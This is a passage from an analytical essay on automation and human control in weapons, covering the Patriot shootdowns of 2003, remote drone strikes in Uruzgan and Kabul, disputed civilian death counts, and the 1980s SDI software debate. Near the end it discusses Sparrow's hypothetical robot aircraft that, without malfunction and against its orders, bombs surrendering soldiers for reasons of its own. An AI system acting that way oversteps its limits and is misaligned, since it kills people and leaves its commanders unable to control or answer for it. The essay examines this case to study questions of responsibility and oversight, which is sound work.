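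Crowe was not a neutral judge. He had first told the public that the aircraft was diving, flying at over 500 miles an hour and outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares these claims with Fogarty's findings, which contradict all three. The ship's warnings also gave its position as international waters, but Crowe acknowledged in 1992 that it had been inside Iranian waters.

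### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly jets. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted 41,000 flights by American and allied aircraft in 30 days, while Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The board judged that the crews had certainly stopped eight and probably the ninth. But friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a very small error rate was dangerous. If the system had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced four false targets alongside the nine real ones.

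In the early hours of 23 March, a Patriot missile killed the pilot and navigator of a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The computer had classified the Tornado as one because of its flight path and lack of an IFF reply. The computer's criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado fit them.

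The battery sent the aircraft an encrypted IFF query and got no answer. The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably because of a power loss that the cockpit instruments did not show. All coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded them into this Patriot. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could contact headquarters only through a neighbouring unit and had limited information about the surrounding air traffic.

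The crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched. The rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The British inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course.

American investigators blamed the failed IFF and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a military news report. The British board listed more causes, including the computer's criteria, the crew's training and the route the jet had been told to fly. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". The British account is more convincing because it explains why the system classified an aircraft without a working IFF as a missile.

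As a safeguard, commanders then kept batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone had taken a second look. Hawley describes how this failed on 2 April. The system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, a false track later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare to fire, but he either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready.

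The Patriot missile flew toward an empty patch of sky, switched on its own seeker and detected a US Navy F/A-18. It killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that Central Command instead found that two batteries had mistaken White's jet itself for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had broken launch procedures, but the published summary did not explain how. Hawley's account is more specific, but he was defending the officer, who he thought did not deserve the reprimand an Army board had recommended.

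Patriot screens had been showing false missiles before then. In an account reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a reporter named Riggs recalls being in a command post where everyone was staring at their screens when a technician from the manufacturer burst in and shouted, "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!"

### Would more automation have saved them?

The best evidence that it would have comes from Fogarty, who concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone. Those data were right, and the crew's reports were wrong. Press reports at the time also faulted the crew. In Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, Pentagon sources said overwrought sailors had misread good radar data.

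But Fogarty was imagining a captain with better information, not a ship that fired by itself. Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter. In automatic mode, it would have applied whatever rule the crew had written. A rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft within 10 miles would still have destroyed Flight 655. A rule to fire only at descending aircraft would have spared it, but would also have spared a fighter attacking from level flight.

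The frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, did not have Aegis. Two of its crew identified the aircraft as a regular passenger flight and said they told an officer, who did not remember hearing it. The captain judged that the aircraft was no threat. People on the Sides judged the aircraft correctly with less advanced equipment, but their ship was not in a gunfight and the airliner was not heading straight for it.

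The Patriot cases are clearer. The computer had already misclassified the Tornado, so letting it fire without human approval would only have killed the crew sooner. The F/A-18 was shot down because the system fired without that approval.

A different kind of automation could have helped in all three cases. A code reader that followed the selected aircraft might have prevented the F-14 report, and Fogarty recommended looking into one. The Defense Science Board wanted reliable IFF and data links that would let air defence units share what they saw. These improvements help a crew identify an aircraft and leave the decision to fire with people.

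### How automation shaped the errors

People often attribute such accidents to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This bias can lead someone to act on a false alarm, or to miss a real danger because the machine raised no alarm. The Patriot crew who fired at the Tornado came closest to acting on a false alarm, but their bias was partly a matter of official policy, since the Army had trained them to trust the system and given them little to check it against.

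The crew of the Vincennes trusted a misleading code from one machine and then ignored a correct altitude from another, relying mostly on each other. In 2003, the standby procedure existed because commanders had stopped trusting the system, and the officer who ordered the launchers to ready lost track of what the system would do next.

Automation still contributed to all three errors, mainly through design. The large screen on the Vincennes showed an aircraft's position and label but could not show its current altitude, so everyone could see the wrong label while the altitude that contradicted it appeared on small readouts. Crowe insisted that Aegis had worked as designed, but he wanted the screens redesigned to separate crucial information from the rest. *Machine Failing* argues that investigators who clear software because it met its specification define failure too narrowly. Crews usually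 try military software only late in its development, when changes are expensive. Hawley remembered an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, and the Army still fielded it.

Writers on military AI have taken up this argument. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* uses the Patriot cases to argue that automation can remove some human errors while introducing new ones. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls the weaknesses of such systems "upstream design problems, not operator problems". But design problems alone do not explain these accidents. Better screens would not have stopped the gunboat battle around the Vincennes or made the airliner's pilot answer, and the Tornado might have survived if its IFF had worked or planners had routed it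 away from the Patriots.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. After the second shootdown, the Air Force went further and barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for crews to ask permission, though luckily Iraq fired no more of them.

Hawley also doubts that people can supervise such a system well. A general had asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley thinks people are very bad at this kind of watching. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. He had warned the Army about most of these dangers in a 1992 paper. After 2003 the Army began teaching crews to question the system's classifications, but it did not make their training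 much longer.

The Navy had a similar accident in December 2024, when the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived. The crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship missile after months of attacks by the Houthi movement in Yemen, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that many problems contributed, some of them systemic, and that a second jet narrowly escaped.

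## Armed drones flown by remote crews, 2001–2021

After the armed Firebee of 1971, the US Air Force did not put missiles on another drone for almost thirty years. It then chose the Predator, which until then had been used only for surveillance. The Predator first flew in 1994 and weighed less than a small car. It had a four-cylinder engine and flew at about 80 knots, while cameras in a turret under the nose filmed the ground day and night. The Predator had a satellite dish inside a bulge where a crewed aircraft has its cockpit.

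In 1999 NATO bombed Serbian forces in Kosovo, a mountainous province often under cloud, and kept most of its aircraft above 15,000 feet to protect them from missiles. A Predator could fly below the cloud and find a tank, but the pilots who had to bomb it could not see the drone's video. Controllers in Italy watched the video and tried to direct the pilots by describing hills and buildings over the radio. Within three weeks, engineers fitted the drone with a laser that could mark a target for other aircraft (Whittle, 2011, *Predator's Big Safari*). In the only strike made with the laser before the war ended, an operator watched a Serbian vehicle drive into a building and pointed the laser at it, and an A-10 attack aircraft dropped the bomb.

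General John Jumper, who had suggested the laser, decided in 2000 that the Predator should carry a weapon. Air Force engineers offered him an experimental small bomb, the Army's Hellfire anti-tank missile, and LOCAAS, the small weapon designed to search for vehicles by itself. LOCAAS would not go into production before 2007. The Army had more than 11,000 Hellfires in stock, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator*, and each weighed only 98 pounds. Jumper chose the Hellfire, which required someone to hold a laser on the target for every shot. In Whittle's account, the briefing Jumper received covered cost, risk and delivery dates, and did not mention human control.

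The engineers worried that the missile's exhaust would burn the light aircraft or throw it into a spin. The lawyers also thought an armed pilotless aircraft might count as a ground-launched cruise missile, which the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1987 to give up. Until a Pentagon committee ruled, the team could not attach a missile to a complete Predator, so they took the wings off, propped them on sawhorses and ran wires back to the fuselage to test the electronics. The committee cleared the project in December 2000, and a Predator fired its first missile in flight in February 2001.

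By then the CIA wanted the armed Predator. In September 2000, unarmed Predators over Afghanistan had twice filmed a man whom analysts took for Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda. The second time, no submarine was in position to launch a cruise missile, and the missile would have taken most of an hour to arrive anyway. An armed drone could strike within seconds of a decision.

On 7 October 2001, the first night of the American war in Afghanistan, a crew in a control station in the car park of CIA headquarters in Virginia used a Predator drone to follow the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, from his house to a compound in the countryside. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the war, ordered a shot that destroyed a vehicle and killed a couple of men, presumably bodyguards, but Omar escaped. The larger Reaper, which could carry bombs as well as missiles, entered service in 2007 and eventually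 replaced the Predator.

### The people and the signal

A team at an airfield near the war used a direct radio link to launch the drone, then handed it to a crew in the United States, often at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. The pilot flew it, and a sensor operator in the next seat aimed the cameras and the laser. A third person, the mission intelligence coordinator, handled typed messages from analysts and headquarters.

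Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, a geographer's study of a 2010 air strike, traces the route of the signal. It ran by cable across the United States and under the Atlantic to Ramstein Air Base in Germany, up to a satellite, and down to the drone. A geostationary satellite is about 35,800 kilometres up, so one trip to it and down again takes at least:

2 × 35,800 km ÷ 300,000 km/s ≈ 0.24 seconds

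The command and the video showing its effect each make that trip once, which takes 0.48 seconds in total. Crossing some 9,000 kilometres of cable in both directions adds about 0.09 seconds, so the pilot waits at least 0.57 seconds to see the result of a command. Compressing and encrypting the video adds more, and crews usually spoke of a delay of one or two seconds. That delay makes landing hazardous, so the local team took over again at the end of the flight.

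The missile's flight time mattered more for hitting a target than the 0.57-second delay. A Hellfire took about 17 seconds to reach its target in one of the 2001 tests, according to Jalopnik's *The Q-1 Predator Became A History-Changing Deadly Missile Slinger 15 Years Ago* (2016). A car moving at 10 metres a second covers about 6 metres during the delay and 170 metres during a 17-second flight. The sensor operator had to keep the laser on the car throughout the flight. If a child ran into view, the operator could still divert the missile by moving the laser spot, provided the missile had time to turn.

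Keeping one Predator over one place for 24 hours took about 168 people, by the Air Force's count in 2011, and a Reaper took somewhat more. The total included mechanics, several shifts of pilots and sensor operators, and the analysts who studied the video. An F-16 fighter took fewer than 100 people per mission, though each mission lasted only a few hours.

People still performed every step up to the weapon's release, and a commander, sometimes advised by a lawyer, had to approve the strike. Each armed drone attack involved many more people than an attack with a rifle or a crewed bomber. Official inquiries into two strikes, in 2010 and 2021, show how such a large group could still misidentify its targets.

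### Uruzgan, February 2010

At about five in the morning on 21 February 2010, the crew of an American gunship over central Afghanistan saw two vehicles meet on a dirt road and flash their headlights. A few miles south, a dozen American special forces soldiers and some Afghan troops were preparing to search the village of Khod. According to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*, the soldiers radioed six minutes later that their commander intended to destroy the vehicles and the people in them.

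The vehicles, soon joined by a third, carried more than 30 civilians, including shopkeepers, students, patients and families with small children. Before ordering a strike, the commander needed a "positive identification" that the people in them were armed and posed an imminent threat. After the gunship ran low on fuel and left, he came to rely on a Predator crew in Nevada.

Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* describes the next hours using the Army's investigation file. Video analysts in Florida, called screeners, reported a child beside one of the vehicles. The sensor operator doubted that children would be out so early, and when the screeners reported two children, the pilot relayed this as "possible children". The crew took the passengers' stopping to pray as a sign that they were Taliban, and when the passengers got out without rifles, the crew assumed the rifles were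 still in the vehicles.

Shortly before seven, two jets flew over and the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The screeners typed that the convoy was leaving the area and already too far away to be outflanking the soldiers. The pilot never passed this on, and the crew kept looking for roads that might bring the vehicles back toward the village.

| Who | Where | Could they see the convoy? | What they concluded |
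|---|---|---|---|
| Predator crew | Nevada | On video | Taliban, perhaps outflanking the soldiers |
| Screeners | Florida | On video | Children present; vehicles leaving the area |
| Ground commander | Khod | No | Taliban about to surround his troops |
| Helicopter crews | A nearby firebase | Not until they attacked | Soldiers at Khod were already in a fight |
| Staff lawyer | Kandahar | On video | No hostile act or intent |
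| Special forces colonel | Bagram | On video | Still driving toward Khod; strike soon |

The colonel later admitted that he had not looked at a map and had missed the symbol on the video that showed which way the vehicles were going. The commander had asked for aircraft as a precaution, but the request reached the helicopter crews as a report of a battle, which misled them. The commander thought the convoy could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes, while one of the helicopter pilots guessed about three hours.

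At Kandahar the lawyer advised against an air strike, and his superiors agreed to send other helicopters to stop and search the convoy. The commander at Khod did not know this. His satellite radio was probably off to save its batteries, and intercepted Taliban messages had convinced him that an attack was coming. A little before nine he cleared the two helicopters to fire, and their missiles hit the first and third vehicles. The convoy was then about 15 kilometres from Khod, nearly three times as far away as when the night began. The strike killed up to 23 people and injured 12.

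The drone did not fire, but its crew had supplied much of the target identification. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the Army's inquiry, found their reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). One of his investigators counted 19 passages in the transcript where the crew seemed set on confirming a target. Their squadron commander replied that the soldiers on the ground had wanted a strike before the Predator crew did. Both accounts were right, as Geographical Imaginations also concludes. The soldiers had announced their intention to strike six minutes after the headlights flashed, and the crew then spent more than three hours finding support for it.

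McHale also blamed the command posts in Afghanistan for failing to give the commander proper analysis. Four officers received reprimands and two received milder admonishments, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). Holder argues in *Compliance Trap* (2022) that the legal tests were part of the problem, because people who need evidence of weapons and hostile intent before they may fire start looking for it in the video. The crew did behave this way, but the lawyer applied the same tests to the same video and reached the right answer.

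### Kabul, August 2021

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans at Kabul airport during the American evacuation. Three days later the Americans expected another attack. General Kenneth McKenzie said at a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021) that more than 60 intelligence reports had arrived in 36 hours, and that several mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. As many as six Reapers were watching a compound that analysts linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State.

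At 8:52 in the morning, a white Corolla driven by Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, stopped there, and its occupants collected a bag. It looked like a computer bag, which the airport bomber had also used. A team in Qatar followed Ahmadi around the city for the next eight hours. In the afternoon, men at his office loaded the car with water containers, which the team mistook for explosives, as Michigan Public (2021) reports.

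At 4:51 Ahmadi backed the car into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. The team saw only two men and decided to strike while the car was stationary, partly to reduce the risk to bystanders. The missile hit at 4:53 and killed Ahmadi, two other men and seven children. The team took the large fireball as proof that the car held explosives, but investigators thought a propane tank behind it had probably caught fire. CNN later reported that the CIA had warned about children seconds before impact, too late to divert the missile.

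Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found that the video showed a child in the courtyard two minutes before the launch, but nobody noticed at the time, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a summary of his findings, attributes the mistake to "confirmation bias", errors in carrying out the strike and poor communication, but finds no violation of law. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *'Confirmation Bias' Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* reports that the supporting teams could reach the people running the strike only by typed chat, as at Uruzgan.

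Said told reporters not to generalise from an unusual strike made under pressure. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* objects that his account raises questions about how the whole drone programme identifies people. The objection is sound, since McKenzie himself said it "was not a rushed strike" and the team had eight hours of video. Like the Kabul team, the Uruzgan crew had started from a suspicion, watched for hours and interpreted ordinary behaviour to fit it. No computer had proposed either target, so automation bias does not explain these errors.

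### Force without risk to pilots

Critics repeated the warning in the 1973 essay on remote war that governments would attack more readily with no pilots to lose. Strikes outside the main war zones rose from about 50 under President George W. Bush to 528 under Barack Obama by July 2016, according to *Questioning Obama's Drone Deaths Data* (Zenko, 2016). In 2011, the Obama administration told Congress that its air campaign in Libya did not amount to "hostilities" needing approval, partly because Americans faced no serious risk of casualties.

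Governments had found ways to avoid casualties among their own forces before armed drones. President Clinton fired cruise missiles at Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998, and NATO fought the whole Kosovo air war from a height chosen to protect its pilots. Nobody can say how many of the later drone strikes would otherwise have been cruise missile strikes or commando raids, and how many would not have happened at all. But it is hard to believe that any U.S. president would have sent pilots over Pakistan hundreds of times when they might be captured.

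Strawser (2010), a philosopher and former Air Force officer, argues in *Moral Predators* that protecting pilots is a duty. If an attack is justified and a drone can carry it out as well as a crewed aircraft, ordering a pilot to go risks the pilot's life for no gain, which Strawser considers wrong. He compares this to sending a technician to defuse a bomb by hand when a robot could do the job. He concludes that an air force fighting a just war must use drones whenever they work as well as crewed aircraft and harm no more innocent people.

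Strawser answers the objection that drones make war too easy by arguing that a definite danger to a pilot today outweighs a guess about what governments may do later. Keeping soldiers in danger to restrain their leaders does seem odd, since nobody proposes taking away their body armour for that reason. Others call it unfair to kill an enemy who cannot shoot back, but Strawser thinks soldiers with a just cause don't owe their opponents an equal chance.

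Strawser's argument depends on drones being as discriminating as the aircraft they replace. He expected that a pilot who was not in danger could take more time to identify a target. Geographical Imaginations cites a study of military records from Afghanistan in 2010–11, which found that drone strikes were ten times as likely as strikes by crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties. If the difference was mainly due to training, better training would restore Strawser's case, but the duty to use drones that he argued for did not hold for the drone force that existed then.

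### Targets outside war zones, and targets without names

In November 2002 a CIA Predator killed six men in a car in Yemen, where the United States was not at war. Strikes in Pakistan began in 2004, and in 2011 a strike in Yemen killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen and al-Qaeda propagandist who officials said also helped plan attacks.

The American government argued that it was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, which Congress had authorised in 2001, and that it could attack the group's members in countries that would not or could not stop them. But Philip Alston, the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, argued in his *Study on Targeted Killings* (2010) that outside an armed conflict a state may kill only to prevent an immediate threat to life, as a police officer may, so a planned killing would almost never be legal. They therefore disagreed mainly about whether a state at war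 with a group may attack its members anywhere, a question that applies equally to commando raids.

A Justice Department paper that leaked in 2013 also interpreted "imminent" loosely. It argued that a senior al-Qaeda leader could pose an imminent threat even without clear evidence of a specific attack in the near future. That comes close to saying that such leaders are always a threat, which removes most of the limit the word was supposed to set.

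From 2008 the CIA also attacked unidentified people in Pakistan because they behaved like militants. Officials called these attacks "signature strikes". Drone crews often had to judge men by where they drove, whom they met and what they carried. Defenders point out that soldiers in any war shoot at enemies without knowing their names, though those enemies usually wear uniforms or are shooting. In January 2015 an American strike on an al-Qaeda compound killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. The CIA had watched the compound for a long time without learning that they were inside.

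### Distance and stress

Alston also warned that people who killed through screens might develop a "Playstation" mentality. The official record of the Uruzgan crew's conversation, published in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011), gives his warning some support. The sensor operator called the convoy a "sweet target", and after the missiles hit, one of the crew joked about treating a chest wound.

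Studies of drone crews as a group do not suggest that they were indifferent to killing. *Mental Health Diagnoses and Counseling Among Pilots of Remotely Piloted Aircraft in the United States Air Force* (Otto and Webber, 2013) compared the medical records of 709 drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. It found similar rates of mental health problems in the two groups after allowing for differences such as age and earlier illness. *An Analysis of Post-Traumatic Stress Symptoms in United States Air Force Drone Operators* (Chappelle and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 1,084 operators and found significant symptoms in 4.3 per cent, compared with what it gave as the usual rate of 10 to 18 per cent among troops returning from deployment. Some operators may have hidden symptoms to protect their careers.

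In earlier Air Force surveys, nearly half of drone pilots reported high stress, but they mostly blamed long hours, changing shifts and too few staff. Drone crews may also watch a man with his family for days before killing him, and then watch people collect his body, which few bomber pilots see.

However, stress does not improve judgement, and what each person expected to see explains more about the Uruzgan strike than distance does. The screeners were as far from Afghanistan as the Predator crew, but they correctly reported the children and the convoy's direction. The commander on the ground, who believed his life was in danger, was wrong about the convoy's identity and purpose.

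### Counting the dead

In July 2016 the American government published its first total for strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. In its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported between 64 and 116 civilian deaths over seven years and acknowledged that outside groups had much higher figures. Its *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017) covered one more year.

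| Source | Period | Strikes | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | January 2009–December 2015 | 473 | 64–116 |
| Outside groups, as the same office summarised them | January 2009–December 2015 | Varies | Over 200 to just over 900 |
| Zenko, averaging three outside groups | Bush presidency–July 2016 | About 578 | About 474 |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | 2016 | 53 | 1 |

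Zenko's total covers more years than the official one, so the two are not directly comparable. The outside groups' range covers the same seven years as the official total, and even its low end is nearly double the highest official figure.

The government attributed the gap mainly to its secret intelligence, which might show that a man reporters counted as a civilian had belonged to an armed group. It also said that militants spread false reports. Outside groups relied largely on news stories, often from places their researchers could not visit, so some of their figures must be wrong too.

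Critics suspected that the government was too quick to count the dead as combatants. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that officials counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless later evidence cleared them. The government denied following such a rule in its 2016 summary. Differences in scope do not obviously support the government's count. According to Long War Journal's *US government releases data on 'counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities'* (2016), the official count included raids and crewed aircraft strikes as well as drone strikes, which should have made it higher.

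Researchers quoted by Common Dreams (2016) had investigated seven of the strikes and found at least 57 dead civilians. If the government's minimum of 64 was right, the other 466 strikes had killed at most seven civilians; its maximum would allow for up to 59. The comparison is a little unfair, because researchers tend to investigate strikes that people have complained about. The government did not list dates and places, so nobody outside it could check which deaths it had counted.

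The Kabul strike shows how a review from the air can fail. Military analysts reported possible civilian deaths within minutes, according to a Common Dreams account of documents that the *New York Times* obtained. Three days later the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff still called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake after 19 days, after reporters had visited the house and spoken to the family and Ahmadi's colleagues. Reporters could rarely do that in the tribal areas of Pakistan or in rural Yemen. The official figures for civilian deaths there are probably too low, though nobody knows by how much. In 2019 President Trump cancelled the order requiring the government to publish them.

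### Links, bandwidth and crews

Predators and Reapers worked well only where nobody could seriously interfere with them. General Michael Hostage, who ran the Air Force's combat aircraft, said in 2013 that they were "useless in a contested environment", because an enemy with fighters or modern missiles could easily shoot them down. Such an enemy could also jam the satellite link. Even militants in Iraq had used $26 software to record Predator video, which the Americans had not encrypted.

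A drone that lost its link to the crew was supposed to follow a stored route until they regained control. In September 2009 a Reaper over Afghanistan stopped responding and flew on toward the border, and an American F-15 shot it down before it could cross.

Satellite capacity was scarce too. By one widely quoted estimate, a single Global Hawk, a large unarmed surveillance drone, could use 500 megabits a second, five times as much as the entire American military used in the 1991 Gulf War. Predators needed far less, but each one sent video throughout its flight, so every extra patrol needed more satellite time and more analysts to watch the footage.

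The Air Force found crews even harder to supply. Each round-the-clock patrol needed 168 people, so the 65 it was trying to maintain would have needed almost 11,000. In 2015 it was losing about 240 drone pilots a year and training about 180, and it cut patrols to 60.

More automation could ease these problems. A drone that could recognise its target with an onboard computer would not need a link at the moment of attack or constant video transmission, and one person might supervise several drones. The Air Force could tolerate the shortages while its opponents had little ability to jam its drones. In Ukraine, jamming cut off small drones every day, so engineers had a more urgent reason to let them finish attacks on their own.

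## The case against letting machines choose whom to kill, and the replies

In October 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, proposed spending about $600 million over five years on computers that could see, understand speech and reason. Armies had used guided missiles and remotely piloted vehicles, but the proposal, *Strategic Computing*, described "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" that would travel long distances to scout and attack.

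DARPA's plan describes a recent battle to explain why weapons needed better computers. One side had a radar that was supposed to follow aircraft through any manoeuvre. The other side had the same radar and had worked out how to fool it. Its pilots flew in groups of four, then split up in four directions, and the radar kept pointing at the middle of the spreading group until it had lost all of them. Programmers back home needed several days to fix this. DARPA saw the episode as a reason to build computers that could adapt to surprises. It is just as good a reason not to let computers decide when to fire, because an enemy will always look for the case that the programmers missed.

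### Software that nobody could try out

Earlier that year President Reagan had asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The result was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", a project to shoot down missiles in flight. DARPA expected such a defence to depend almost completely on automation, because people could not react in time. Roland (2002) writes in *Strategic Computing*, a history of DARPA's programme, that the agency's director, Robert Cooper, thought SDI would not work. Cooper handed $300 million of missile-defence research to the new SDI office instead of running it himself.

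In June 1985 David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked on software for military aircraft, resigned from the panel advising SDI on its computers. The panel's nine members earned $1,000 a day, according to *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985). Parnas had no general objection to weapons research, but in the essays he sent with his resignation, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), he argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust this particular program.

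His argument starts from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. If a slightly heavier lorry crosses a bridge, the bridge bends slightly more, so an engineer can test a few loads and trust the results in between. A program can behave perfectly for one input and absurdly for the next. To be certain of it, a tester would have to try every combination of conditions, and the number of combinations doubles with each condition added:

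combinations = 2ⁿ, for *n* independent yes-or-no conditions

At a million tests a second, checking every combination of 40 yes-or-no conditions would take about 13 days, and 60 conditions would take about 36,500 years. Large programs have far more than 60.

Programmers cope with errors by releasing software anyway and fixing them as users find them. Parnas recalled that the Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter, and that the walls of computer trucks used in Vietnam still had debugging notes on them. A missile defence would get no such trial, because its first real use would be in a nuclear war, against decoys nobody had seen before and with an enemy destroying parts of the network. The war would end before anyone could correct a mistake.

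Parnas did not expect artificial intelligence to help. Programmers built the "expert systems" of the time by coding human experts' rules of thumb and adding another rule whenever a case went wrong. "One never knows when the program will fail," he wrote. He also doubted mathematical proofs of correctness. Those he had seen covered fewer than 500 lines of code, and nobody could write an exact description of what the defence should do. Researchers have since applied proof methods to much larger programs, but a proof still shows only that a program matches its description.

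That August, a group of computer scientists drafted a reply, *Statement on SDI* (1985), which survives in the files of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. The group argued that no principle of computer science prevents people from writing 10 million or 100 million correct lines of code. They cited AT&T's telephone switching program, which had nearly 50 million lines, as a success, and accused the critics of exaggerating their expertise to support a political cause.

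Size alone does not prove that missile-defence software would fail, but AT&T's telephone network is a weak comparison. Its engineers had years of real calls to learn from, and no enemy was trying to confuse the exchanges. Even so, a software fault disrupted AT&T's long-distance network for nine hours in January 1990. The engineers had time to find the fault, but they would not have that time during a missile attack. The panel Parnas had left gave a better reply when it proposed letting groups of weapons work more independently, so that no single program had to run the whole battle. *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (Parnas 1986) argues only that, without actual use to confirm that the software was correct, the United States could not rely on it enough to give up nuclear deterrence.

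The United States never built the system, so the dispute was never tested in practice. Parnas's argument is strongest for large networks facing an enemy who adapts. It is weaker for a small weapon that an army can test in a thousand flights, though those tests will not include whatever the enemy invents next.

### Soldiers at the mercy of their machines

Other computer scientists objected to SDI's politics as well as its software. UC Berkeley CS Division's *Statement on Star Wars* (1985) argued that a limited defence would speed up the arms race, and its signatories promised not to "apply for or accept support" from SDI. This was an organised boycott, unlike Wiener's solitary refusal in 1947.

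Jonathan Jacky, a programmer at the University of Washington, wrote about the software problem for a general audience in *The Atlantic* in June 1985. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky (2023) looks back on that article and on a 1987 book chapter about DARPA's programme. The chapter criticised the "wide-eyed claims" people were making for AI. At a conference in 1987, he heard the roboticist Rod Brooks say that researchers outside DARPA's self-driving vehicle project were doing better work for less money.

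Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, whose newsletter published Roth's scale of autonomy, opposed both programmes. Three of its leading members, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, argued in 1984 that an AI system may act wrongly in any situation its designers did not foresee, so nobody should let one make decisions that could be catastrophic.

Gary Chapman, the group's director, was more concerned about the troops. The Pentagon presented automation as a way to keep soldiers alive. Chapman replied that it left them dependent on complicated machines, "with diminishing control over their own fate", according to Stanford's *Arguments For*, a student web page that draws on his article. The page also gives the Pentagon's reasons for wanting robots: Warsaw Pact armies had two or three times as many conventional weapons as NATO, the number of American males aged 15 to 19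 had fallen from 10.7 million to 8.6 million, and machines could fight where gas or radiation would kill people. These are good reasons, but they don't answer Chapman's complaint about robots that fail.

Engineers could in principle answer nearly all of these objections by building a reliable machine. Starting in 2007, philosophers and roboticists added arguments that might apply even to a reliable one.

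### Who answers for the deaths

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, imagined a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There is no malfunction, and the aircraft has reasons of its own, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. In "Killer Robots" (2007) he asks whom a court could fairly punish. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An army may fight only if people can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
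2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned that the machine might choose badly and they could not predict its choices.
3. The commander is not responsible if the choice to bomb did not follow from the orders.
4. The machine is not responsible, because punishment means nothing to a thing that cannot suffer.
5. So nobody is responsible, and an army should not use such a machine.

The usual reply is to dispute the third premise. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that a chain of human decisions always leads up to a weapon's use, so somebody is always responsible. Paul Scharre made a similar point in a lecture, saying that an autonomous weapon "is no more a legal agent than an M16 rifle is" (Stanford News, *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*).

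This works well for a weapon like the Harpy, because an officer who launches one at radars knows what it will do and can answer for it. It works less well for Sparrow's aircraft. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and an officer who sent out a well-tested machine in good faith had neither, so perhaps nobody is guilty of the massacre, even though the officer is responsible for sending the aircraft.

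Sparrow's first premise may also be too demanding. People made the decisions that killed the passengers of Flight 655 and the Ahmadi family in Kabul, and no court convicted anyone. Still, investigators could question those people and find out what they had believed. The gap in accountability existed before autonomous weapons, though these weapons would widen it if they left nobody to question.

### Would a robot obey the law better?

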